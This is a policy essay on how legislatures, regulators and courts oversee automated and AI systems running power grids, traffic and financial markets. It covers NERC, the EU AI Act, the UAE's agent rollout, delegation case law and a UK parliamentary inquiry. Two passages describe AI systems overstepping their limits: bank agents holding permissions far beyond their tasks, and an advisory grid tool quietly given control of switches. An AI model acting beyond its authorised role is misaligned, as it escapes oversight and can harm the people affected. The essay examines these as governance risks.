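The US power industry writes many of the rules for its own grid. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, in which it told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single organisation to develop mandatory reliability standards. In 2006, FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit.

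Under NERC's long-standing procedure, a team made up largely of industry engineers drafts a standard and invites comments. Registered voters from ten groups, including grid owners, generators, electricity users and public authorities, then vote on it. The draft passes if it gets two-thirds of the weighted vote. NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. Once FERC approves a standard, companies that break it face fines.

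NERC's standard for under-frequency load shedding, which FERC approved in 2012, requires regional planners to design a scheme that can cope with a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of demand. It also limits how far the frequency may fall. The standard leaves planners and utilities to choose which neighbourhoods lose power, so no one votes on the order of disconnection in Congress, at FERC or in the industry ballot.

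This process is also lawful, because the 2005 Act sets it up. Its weakness is that companies vote on rules they will have to obey. FERC's power to refuse a draft is a real but clumsy check, because sending back a weak draft leaves the old standard, or no standard, in place while the industry tries again.

### A licence that already covers it

Many systems need no separate approval. A business that already holds a licence chooses its own software, and the regulator mostly checks afterwards whether the business met the licence's conditions.

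Knight Capital, the broker that lost more than $400 million in 2012, was already registered with the SEC, so it did not need anyone's approval to install new trading software. Its staff failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server began sending out millions of orders. An SEC rule from 2010 required brokers to have controls that would stop erroneous orders, but it did not require approval of the software. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had broken that rule. The software was rule-based and developed in-house, but Knight's registration would also have covered a learned system from a supplier.

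Markets would be hard to run if a regulator had to approve every update to trading software. Firms change their code constantly, so the regulator would either delay urgent repairs or approve most updates without reading them. But without advance approval, the regulator may first hear of a bad system when it fails.

Licence conditions and supervisory guidance can also fall behind the technology. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, cite the model risk management guidance that US bank regulators revised in April 2026. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to cover them through their general risk management. So a bank that replaces a conventional model with an agent may move from detailed to general guidance without evading anything. It still has to manage the risk, but its supervisor has fewer specific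 expectations to hold it to.

Guda and colleagues, who are consultants, also describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, but an outdated policy left in their database made them demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The consultants' security testing missed the mistake, and an internal audit later found it. The example is minor and comes from outside trading, but it shows how heavily supervision after the fact depends on what the operator looks for and reports.

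US electricity companies face one more public check, because state commissions decide which of a company's costs its customers should pay. A commission can therefore question an expensive AI system, but it may look mainly at the price and say little about what the system's goals should be, as Fresno's council did when it bought traffic software.

### When advice is connected to the controls

An advisory system can start acting on its own without a new purchase or licence. Suppose a grid company's software proposes switching plans, and the company's dispatchers accept 98 per cent of them over a year. The company then lets the software carry out any plan that involves fewer than five switches. This changes only a setting, not the supplier, model or contract, so anyone who approved the software as an adviser may not know that it now carries out plans itself.

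The possibility that an advisory system will gain control without a vote is best treated as a risk, not as an established practice on grids or roads. In a related case, San Diego police began using video from the city's streetlights without a new council vote, but this gave the lights a new purpose, not control over anything. Guda and colleagues' deployment of agents at a bank is a closer example. The bank's access management systems assumed that every user was an employee with a defined job, so the agents ended up with accounts whose permissions went far beyond their tasks, and reviewers could find no role that justified them. An advisory system with such an account could operate the controls even if nobody had decided that it should.

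On the main US grid, existing rules require a company to submit a remedial action scheme for technical review before switching on a new one or changing what an existing one does. That could cover an AI tool that starts to disconnect lines or generators by itself. But NERC's standards largely exclude local distribution networks, where utilities are already experimenting with automatic rerouting.

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a system's "provider", usually the company that developed it. If an operator changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the operator becomes the provider and takes on those duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, sets out the help that the original supplier then owes, including technical documents, known ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system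 was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An operator that connects such a system to its controls anyway must meet the duties without the supplier's help.

A company can evade review deliberately by raising the limit from five switches to ten, then to 20, so that no single step looks large enough to report. It can also bypass review through carelessness, if nobody notices that the advisory system has an operator's account. The result could be the same for people who lose power. The simplest protection is to state in the original approval or contract that the system may only advise, so that connecting it to the controls requires a new decision.

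### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The fourth route depends on exceptions in disclosure law. Annex III of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers must test and document these components, record events and allow for human oversight. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Providers also check their own compliance, without an outside examiner.

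Infrastructure is exempt from several duties that would have given the public or the people affected more information. The table follows the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Duty | Most other uses in Annex III | Infrastructure safety components |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) | Public bodies and private providers of public services have to do this | Exempt |
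| Register the system (Article 49) | Mostly in an EU database that the public can search | In a national register, which need not be public |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects (Article 86) | Required if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Exempt |

One argument for these exceptions is that a public list of the software that protects a grid could help an attacker. Another is that a relay that reacts to frequency makes no decision about a named person, but this argument fails for a controller that chooses which districts lose power. In the hypothetical city where the outlying district loses power in every emergency, *Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act would not require anyone to assess the effect on its residents' rights beforehand, and Article 86 would not entitle a resident to an explanation afterwards. The Omnibus changed only how organisations carry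 out Article 27 assessments, and left this exception in place.

The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

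Three of the systems already described show how this might work in the EU:

- A learned load-shedding controller would almost certainly qualify. Its purpose is to prevent a grid from collapsing, and a failure could cut off people who depend on medical equipment at home.
- A traffic optimiser like Surtrac probably would not. Its purpose is to reduce delay, and if it fails, the ordinary controller in the roadside cabinet still prevents conflicting green lights. None of the high-risk duties would then apply, however long the software made pedestrians wait.
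- An agent like the one in Xinchang, which reroutes surplus solar power, is a borderline case. A mistake could damage a transformer without endangering anyone. The general definition mentions property, but the exception for dangerous optimisation systems mentions only health and safety.

According to its preamble, the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the definition because the old one was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk. That concern is fair, since a forecasting tool that saves a utility some paperwork should not need a safety file. But the preamble also leaves it to the provider to determine the system's intended purpose, so a supplier could describe a controller as an efficiency tool to avoid the duties. The test of what happens when the system fails makes this harder because it does not depend on how the supplier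 describes the system, but someone in authority can apply it only if they know the system exists.

Annex III does not list trading. The financial uses on the 2024 list are credit scoring and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed, so adding trading would probably take new legislation. For now, a trading agent falls mainly under EU securities law. A firm that trades by algorithm has to notify its regulator, test its systems and keep records, but it does not need approval for each algorithm.

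The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains in its guidance. According to the preamble, the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Operators therefore have another 16 months to install infrastructure AI before those duties begin, although sector rules on grids and roads still apply.

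The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council adopted both laws, so none of this bypassed a legislature. They could have required more disclosure about infrastructure but chose not to. Anyone who objects to the exceptions is therefore disagreeing with the legislators rather than with the companies that use them.

### When the executive orders it

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying that AI models can run "an independent series of actions without human intervention". The plan came from a presidential directive, and the announcement mentions no bill to authorise it. A taskforce under the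 minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, is to carry out the plan.

On 12 May, the UAE's prime minister reviewed progress on the project to deploy agentic AI, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The cabinet also approved a federal framework and a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Each ministry and federal body forms a team under its own minister or head to carry out the change, set the targets and choose the indicators for judging the result.

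That arrangement is weak because the government will also judge ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology. A team under pressure to move fast is poorly placed to decide whether it has moved too fast. The target is also vague. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reported that Al Gergawi described it in June as 50 per cent of federal operations, procedures and services. A ministry with 100 services could meet the target by converting the 50 simplest, whether they handle 5 per cent of its cases or 95 per cent.

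The official accounts do not name any power grid, financial market or traffic system. The plan is therefore evidence of how an executive can launch a very large AI programme, but not of autonomous control over infrastructure. It is also unclear how many of the agents will make final decisions and how many will prepare work for officials.

At the same meeting that approved the framework, the cabinet also ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care, covering licensing, safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights. So the government does consider a law necessary for some uses of AI. But a law would not guarantee democratic approval, because the Federal National Council, half of whose 40 members are elected, can debate bills but cannot block them. A cabinet decision therefore bypasses less parliamentary control in the UAE than it would in a country whose parliament can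 reject bills.

Executives elsewhere can also act without a prior vote, usually under emergency powers that a legislature has already granted. The SEC, for example, can change or suspend market rules in an emergency without first inviting comments. In September 2008 it used this power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in the shares of hundreds of financial companies. It could presumably also use it to impose an automatic trading limit on every exchange overnight.

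US law limits an SEC emergency order to ten business days, or 30 calendar days with extensions. After that, the SEC needs another legal basis for the rule. An automatic system is harder to withdraw at the deadline than a ban, because exchanges and traders will have rebuilt their software around it by then. Officials turn this lawful power into a way of evading approval if they use it to install a system they intend to keep, and then treat the cost of removing the system as a reason not to ask.

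## When must the legislature itself decide?

An official can stay within a statute and still make a choice that the legislature should have made itself. Courts use different tests for this. German judges ask how seriously a measure affects basic rights, EU judges how much discretion the legislature has handed over, and US judges how much guidance Congress gave. A further question in Britain and Australia is whether a machine can exercise a power that a statute gives to a person.

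The hypothetical load-shedding controller that cuts off the same outlying district in every emergency is a useful test of all these approaches. None of the leading cases involves such a machine, so conclusions about it must be inferred from cases on other subjects.

### What German law reserves for parliament

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, generally allows the state to restrict basic rights only if a statute authorises it. Since the 1970s, the Federal Constitutional Court has also required parliament itself to settle the questions that matter most for basic rights. Under this essential-matters doctrine, the more seriously a measure affects those rights, the more the statute must specify.

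The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned software that lets police search separate police databases together. The state of Hesse bought such a platform from the US company Palantir in 2017, but the state parliament passed a law for it only in 2018, when police were already using it. By the end of 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those they were trying to prevent future crimes, and the law did not require them to identify a specific danger first. The court held this part of the law unconstitutional, along with a similar provision in Hamburg.

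The judges required parliament itself to set the basic limits on which data the police may use and how software may analyse them. The authorities can add technical detail, which needs frequent updating, but they must document it and publish it as general rules. It isn't enough for the police to configure the software to stay within sensible limits, because the statute has to contain them.

The court was especially wary of self-learning systems because they can move so far from their original programming that the state can no longer check them. A statute that lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must therefore explicitly rule out such systems. In other police work, self-learning systems need special safeguards. The judges added that even rigidly programmed software can be too complex for its users to scrutinise, so a rule-based system is not automatically acceptable.

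Only part of this applies to infrastructure. The judgment protects people's control over their personal data, and a controller that measures the load on each power line needs no personal data unless it draws on household smart meters. The court also expressly left open whether parliament must set limits on data and methods when the police act against an identifiable danger. Load shedding begins when the danger is already present, so the court's ban on self-learning systems doesn't automatically apply to a grid emergency.

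The wider doctrine is a better guide. In 1978, in a case about the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor, the same court held that parliament had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear power. Parliament could use open terms in the law, such as the "state of science and technology", and leave the safety standards to the authorities. A controller that keeps disconnecting one district treats its residents worse than their neighbours and can endanger those who depend on medical equipment. By the reasoning in both cases, a German parliament would probably have to decide how to share out the cuts, whom to protect, and whether a learned controller may choose which areas to disconnect. Engineers could then choose a value within a published range for γ, which limits how disproportionate any area's cut may be.

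The court insisted on publication because people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so few sue and judges get little chance to refine the rules. The argument partly applies to power grids too, since residents notice a power cut but can't tell why the controller picked their street.

The court declared Hamburg's provision, which the state had never used, void at once, but let Hesse's stay in force under strict conditions until September 2023 at the latest. The contrast suggests that a system in daily use is harder to stop, which is a good reason to legislate before buying one. GFF, the civil rights group behind the complaints, reports that two more are pending against police software rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

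### Emergency powers in the European Union

The EU's rule on delegation goes back to *Meroni* (1958). An Italian steel company challenged a demand for payments into a scheme that subsidised scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left private bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice annulled the demand. It accepted that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use was open to strict review, but not discretion so wide that the delegate would in effect make policy.

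The Court returned to the question after the financial crisis, when the United Kingdom asked it to annul a power to restrict short selling in an emergency, which a 2012 regulation had given to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), the Court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, said the Court would have to balance the usefulness of agencies against the risk of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013) explains that he recommended annulment on a separate ground, that the power went beyond harmonising national laws.

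The judges upheld the power in January 2014 because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* explains that ESMA can act only if there is a threat to orderly markets or financial stability that national authorities have not addressed or cannot address. It must consider whether a measure would significantly reduce the threat and how it would affect market efficiency, and it can choose between only two kinds of measure, according to Out-Law News. A restriction lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

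The *Meroni* test is a useful guide for a national grid company, although it would not directly govern one because the company is not an EU agency. A load-shedding controller could easily have tighter limits than ESMA. It might act only below 48.8 Hz, only by disconnecting customers, and only until the frequency recovers. But none of those limits determines which district loses power. If an engineer decides that by choosing the controller's objective, the engineer has made policy, even if the controller's powers are narrow.

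A court would also find a learned controller's decisions harder to review than ESMA's. It can compare ESMA's reasons with the criteria in the regulation. It could examine the controller's objective, software version and log of actions, but might find no intelligible reason for a particular cut.

ESMA could not easily hand its own power to software either. A program can instantly detect a 20 per cent fall in prices, but deciding whether national authorities have responded adequately takes judgement. An automatic ban without that assessment would probably need a new regulation.

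### What Congress has to say in advance

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from giving it away. Congress can still let agencies fill in the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle". Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Congress must make clear both the general policy the agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935.

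The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which relies on a private company for the calculations. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment recounts that a federal appeals court objected to this "double-layered delegation" from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025).

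The major questions doctrine is stricter. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorised that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an older provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Notice & Comment suggests that this doctrine helps explain why the justices kept the lenient test in 2025.

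In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the federal energy regulator, FERC, to oversee standards for a reliable grid. That probably satisfies the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, even though the Act was not written with AI controllers in mind. One utility's choice of software for one city is unlikely to trigger the major questions doctrine. A national standard that made every utility let AI decide whom to disconnect might well trigger it, and opponents could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised such a standard. Neither doctrine would do much to help an outlying district that lost power, because neither is about who bears the harm.

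Private standard-setters pose a separate problem. The Supreme Court accepted the FCC's arrangement partly because the agency kept ultimate authority over the private administrator, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*. FERC has less control over NERC, the grid's standard-setter, because it can reject a standard but not rewrite it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a similar arrangement for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could reject a private authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules.

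FERC is in a stronger position than the trade commission was, because it can order NERC to address a particular problem and no standard binds anyone until FERC approves it. NERC's role would therefore probably survive a challenge. But if NERC's members drafted a standard on learned controllers, the obvious weak point would be that FERC cannot correct the text itself.

### Can a machine stand in for an official?

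British courts have long accepted that ministers do not personally make every decision a statute assigns to them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that responsible officials can exercise a minister's powers, since no minister could attend to everything, and that in law the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

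The reasoning in *Carltona* depends on the minister being able to choose and supervise a competent subordinate. Software that applies a fixed formula seems to be an official's tool, like a calculator. A learned controller that weighs one district against another is harder to describe as a tool, and *Carltona* gives no clear basis for treating it as an official.

Parliament has sometimes expressly authorised computers to make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 allows this for certain benefit decisions, if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Its drafters evidently thought express words were necessary, or at least safer than leaving the matter in doubt. Some powers may be too serious for a minister to delegate even to another person. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a minister should have personally considered whether to detain the Northern Irish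 politician Gerry Adams without trial.

Australia's leading case shows what can go wrong when nobody settles the point in advance. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official entered some details into a template and sent the resulting computer-generated letter without reading it. The letter accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described it as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part.

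In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision on the interest required both a conclusion and an outward act, and that the official had reached no conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted they would be rare, because computers were already making decisions without human thought. He argued that an agency should not be able to disown what any outsider would take to be its decision. The Tax Institute (2018) noted that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

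If a court applied the majority's view to automatic load shedding, a resident might have no decision to challenge, because nobody had reached a conclusion about the district. The court might look instead at the engineer's earlier choice of settings, but the engineer may not have had any particular district in mind. The court might also decline to apply *Pintarich*, because the case involved a clerical mismatch rather than an autonomous system, and the majority said that its general description of a decision might not suit every issue. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible reading.

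### Australia's computer-decision statutes

Australian statutes can avoid this problem by expressly treating a computer's decisions as official ones. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision under a statute. The office also advises that the bill should make a minister, senior official or public body responsible, usually by treating the computer's decision as theirs.

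Decisions that take judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", call for more care than questions of fact, such as whether a form arrived on time. According to OPC, Senate committees will check whether a bill lets a computer make such judgements, and whether the computer would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment. The note is drafting advice, not a binding statement of the law, and it covers administrative decisions under legislation, so it probably doesn't apply to a private network company's relay.

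Australia still has no general law on automated decision-making. A Royal Commission recommended a consistent legislative framework in 2023 after investigating Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By 5 November it had not announced when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

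Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Its main features, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), are disclosure of where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's latest stage as the second reading, on the day she introduced it.

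Individual statutes continue to authorise automation, sometimes very broadly. iTnews reported that a government bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Such a clause would give a computer democratic authority to decide but place few limits on its decisions. Parliament has since passed new disability support laws, according to NDIS (2026), the scheme's official website.

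An agency with express legal authority to automate decisions may still not tell the public that it does so. The information regulator looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies that have this authority under statute. Only four disclosed, in the information they must publish, that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on it, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*.

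### Which features call for a statute?

A serious effect on basic rights is the best-established reason for the legislature to decide. It is central to the German cases and also mattered to the British judges in *Adams*. The possible harm matters as well as the average harm. A power cut of a few minutes may be only a nuisance to most people, but the law has to allow for a household with a ventilator.

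The distribution of harm has less direct support in the case law. German equality rights offer the most, while the US delegation tests barely address it. It is still the strongest democratic argument for a legislative vote on the load-shedding controller. Engineers can calculate how much demand to cut, but deciding whether it is fair to disconnect an outlying district five times to save energy for everyone else is a political choice. The people who lose by that choice should be able to hold someone to account.

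All these legal systems treat broad discretion as a warning sign. For a learned controller, it helps to separate the range of actions from the reasons for choosing among them. Nasdaq's model has such a narrow range that the reasons matter little, but a controller that can disconnect any district also needs a rule about which reasons it may act on. Its training does not supply that rule, because people chose the goal it was trained on.

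The legal position changes most abruptly between public and private operators. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a woman in Pennsylvania argued that a private utility had violated her constitutional rights by cutting off her electricity without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the company was not acting as the state, despite heavy state regulation. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, ruled in 2011 that the company that runs Frankfurt airport had to respect basic rights because public authorities owned most of its shares.

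The household loses power in either case. Private ownership may therefore remove a constitutional duty to legislate but strengthen the practical case for legislation, because residents have fewer rights to rely on without it. The table applies the other three features to systems already described. Its last column gives a judgement about good policy, not about what courts would require.

| System | Possible effect on rights | Who bears the harm | Choice left to the software | Is a specific statute needed? |
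|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's AI-timed order | Slight | Mostly traders who chose to use it | Very narrow | No |
| Traffic optimiser like Surtrac | Usually slight | Often pedestrians and side streets | Moderate | No, but the city council should approve the goal |
| Relay with a fixed threshold | Serious for some households | Districts that engineers put first | None | For the principle behind the order, not for the device |
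| Learned load-shedding controller | Serious for some households | Possibly the same district every time | Wide | Yes |

The relay is the awkward case, because choosing neighbourhoods is no less political when no AI is involved. If a legislature regulated only the learned controller, the same unfairness would remain wherever an engineer had written it into a list.

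## Is delegated regulation enough, or is there a gap in democratic oversight?

A lawful delegation can still give the public too little say. Courts decide only whether the law required a legislature to act. The wider question of legitimacy is whether the people who lose by a decision have good reason to accept how it was made. In 2026 a committee of British MPs argued about this with the authorities that oversee AI in finance, and most of the arguments apply to grids and roads too.

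### Why delegate at all?

Elected legislators still choose the goal when they delegate regulation. The UK Parliament tells the Bank of England to protect financial stability, and the Bank works out how. Parliament can question the Bank's officials, change its powers or abolish it.

Delegation also saves legislators time and uses expertise they lack. The SEC took 260 days to review a change of a few milliseconds in Nasdaq's order type, and no legislature could do that for every such change.

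Independence also protects the public from politicians. A minister who could change the order in which districts lose power would be tempted to spare marginal seats before a close election. One who could halt share trading at will might do so whenever prices fell after a budget. Preset triggers, such as a relay that cuts power when grid frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, prevent such abuse because they act without a minister's decision.

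Finally, existing rules bind firms whatever technology they use. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply to a bank's simple formulas as well as its neural networks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, makes senior managers personally answerable for their areas. In November 2026 it reminded firms that the business and its managers keep these duties when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Rules that aren't tied to one technology go out of date more slowly. A law written in 2020 about reinforcement learning, for example, would not have covered the language-model agents that firms are now testing.

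### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to an agency that politicians do not control from day to day. In outline, he would allow it only if:

- the public broadly agrees on the aim, and the legislature can state it clearly enough for outsiders to judge the results;
- politicians would be tempted to break their own promises if they kept the power, as with a promise of low inflation before an election;
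- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work;
- the agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values;
- the legislature is able to supervise the agency and judge whether the whole arrangement works.

He also has rules for the agency's design. The law should state its purpose and powers, who exercises them and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles it follows, and enough information for elected members to debate its work. The law should also specify in advance what happens in an emergency, when the agency may reach the limits of its powers.

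The US market-wide circuit breaker meets these conditions well. Its aim is clear, and its fixed threshold removes the temptation to halt trading whenever a fall is embarrassing. A halt hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell, but it applies to everyone at once.

Load shedding only partly passes the test, because someone has to choose which district loses power. Tucker was writing about public agencies, not software or private companies. Still, if an official with a public mandate should not make that choice, a supplier's engineer has even less right to make it. The obvious solution, which German law would probably require, is for the legislature to decide how to share the cuts and for engineers to do the rest.

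AI trading agents fail a different condition, because hardly anyone wants a crash but nobody yet knows which tools would stop agents from herding. This uncertainty is a reason for the Bank to report often and for Parliament to reconsider the arrangement when there is evidence. It doesn't justify Parliament taking regulation back, because MPs know less about the problem than the Bank does.

### What a broad mandate leaves out

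People who see a democratic gap point out that a mandate can set a clear goal but leave open who loses out. A grid company with a mandate to keep the grid running can prevent ten blackouts by cutting off ten districts once each, or by cutting off the same district ten times. Both plans meet the mandate, but voters did not agree to the second one by supporting the mandate.

They may not have agreed to a new kind of actor either. Holding a senior manager responsible works best if the manager can find out what staff are doing and correct it. That is harder with an agent that makes thousands of decisions before anyone reads its log. Breeden has said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

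Regulators are adopting agents too. The FCA is developing a "market first responder agent" to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale trades, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It is unclear whether it will only flag problems for staff or also act on them. If it acts, software will be using powers that Parliament gave to a body run by people, and the firms it supervises will also rely on software.

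The argument from consent has limits, because legislatures use general words so that a law about vehicles will cover electric cars. New technology should need fresh consent only if it changes something the legislators would have cared about. A faster frequency relay doesn't, but replacing a rota that a councillor could read with a controller that chooses the districts probably does.

Keeping these systems secret is harder to defend than delegating their regulation. A resident who loses power can't tell whether a fallen tree, a relay or a learned controller caused the outage. Voters, journalists and judges can act against a bad system only if they know it exists. The EU's exemption of infrastructure AI from public registration therefore also weakens the oversight that elections, the press and the courts provide.

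### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. On 15 October it questioned four officials in public, including Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee and Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer. The transcript, the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), contains 76 numbered questions.

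The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) came out on 20 January. In it, the MPs accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". They made three main recommendations:

- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically for market shocks caused by AI.
- The FCA should publish practical guidance on how its rules apply to AI, including what it expects of senior managers.
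- By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties", which would let the financial regulators oversee them directly.

The MPs wanted the authorities to make better use of their existing powers and did not call for a parliamentary vote on an AI system.

In replies published on 16 April, the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). For the Bank, Breeden listed work including a 2022 discussion paper with the FCA, a survey of firms every two years, and meetings with banks and insurers. She wrote that the Bank was reviewing whether its technology-neutral approach needed further guardrails, and that it "will not hesitate to act when justified".

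Both sides were partly right. The Bank had clearly been studying the problem, but a regulator can study a risk while waiting to regulate it, and neither the Bank nor the FCA had written binding rules specifically for AI. Waiting was defensible when so few firms reported broadly autonomous agents. The weakness in Breeden's letter is that it gives no threshold for action. If agents later cause a crash, MPs will be unable to show that the Bank acted later than it had promised. The Bank could promise, for example, to review its rules once agents place 5 per cent of orders in a major market.

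Most of the outside contacts in the letter are with financial firms, industry groups and other authorities, and Breeden cites the industry's support for the current approach. The Bank should ask firms about AI because they know best how they use it, but their approval is poor evidence that the rules protect everyone else.

### What the authorities did next

The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable but didn't commit to the dedicated test that the MPs wanted. It is studying scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and core markets, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and simulating how agents might herd. This should improve the Bank's understanding, but it will do less to show whether a particular firm could withstand a shock from AI trading. The committee wanted to make firms ready for such a shock.

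The FCA did more of what the committee had asked. In response to a recommendation from the MPs, it committed in March to sharing examples of good and poor practice, and it published them on 19 October with 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that the committee had any effect.

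The value of the guidance is less certain. It creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at law firm BCLP, complained that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports. In late November the FCA added a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), with its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, which could answer some of Rundle's criticism.

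The FCA's findings suggest both a weakness and a strength in delegated regulation. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, so when risks emerged there was no clear way to challenge decisions, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Those firms were already subject to the technology-neutral rules, which evidently hadn't been enough. However, the FCA used its existing powers to discover the problem.

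The critical third parties regime is the most informative example of what parliamentary votes achieve. Parliament created the power to designate suppliers in 2023, and the regulators published their final rules in November 2024. By April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia", Bruce reported.

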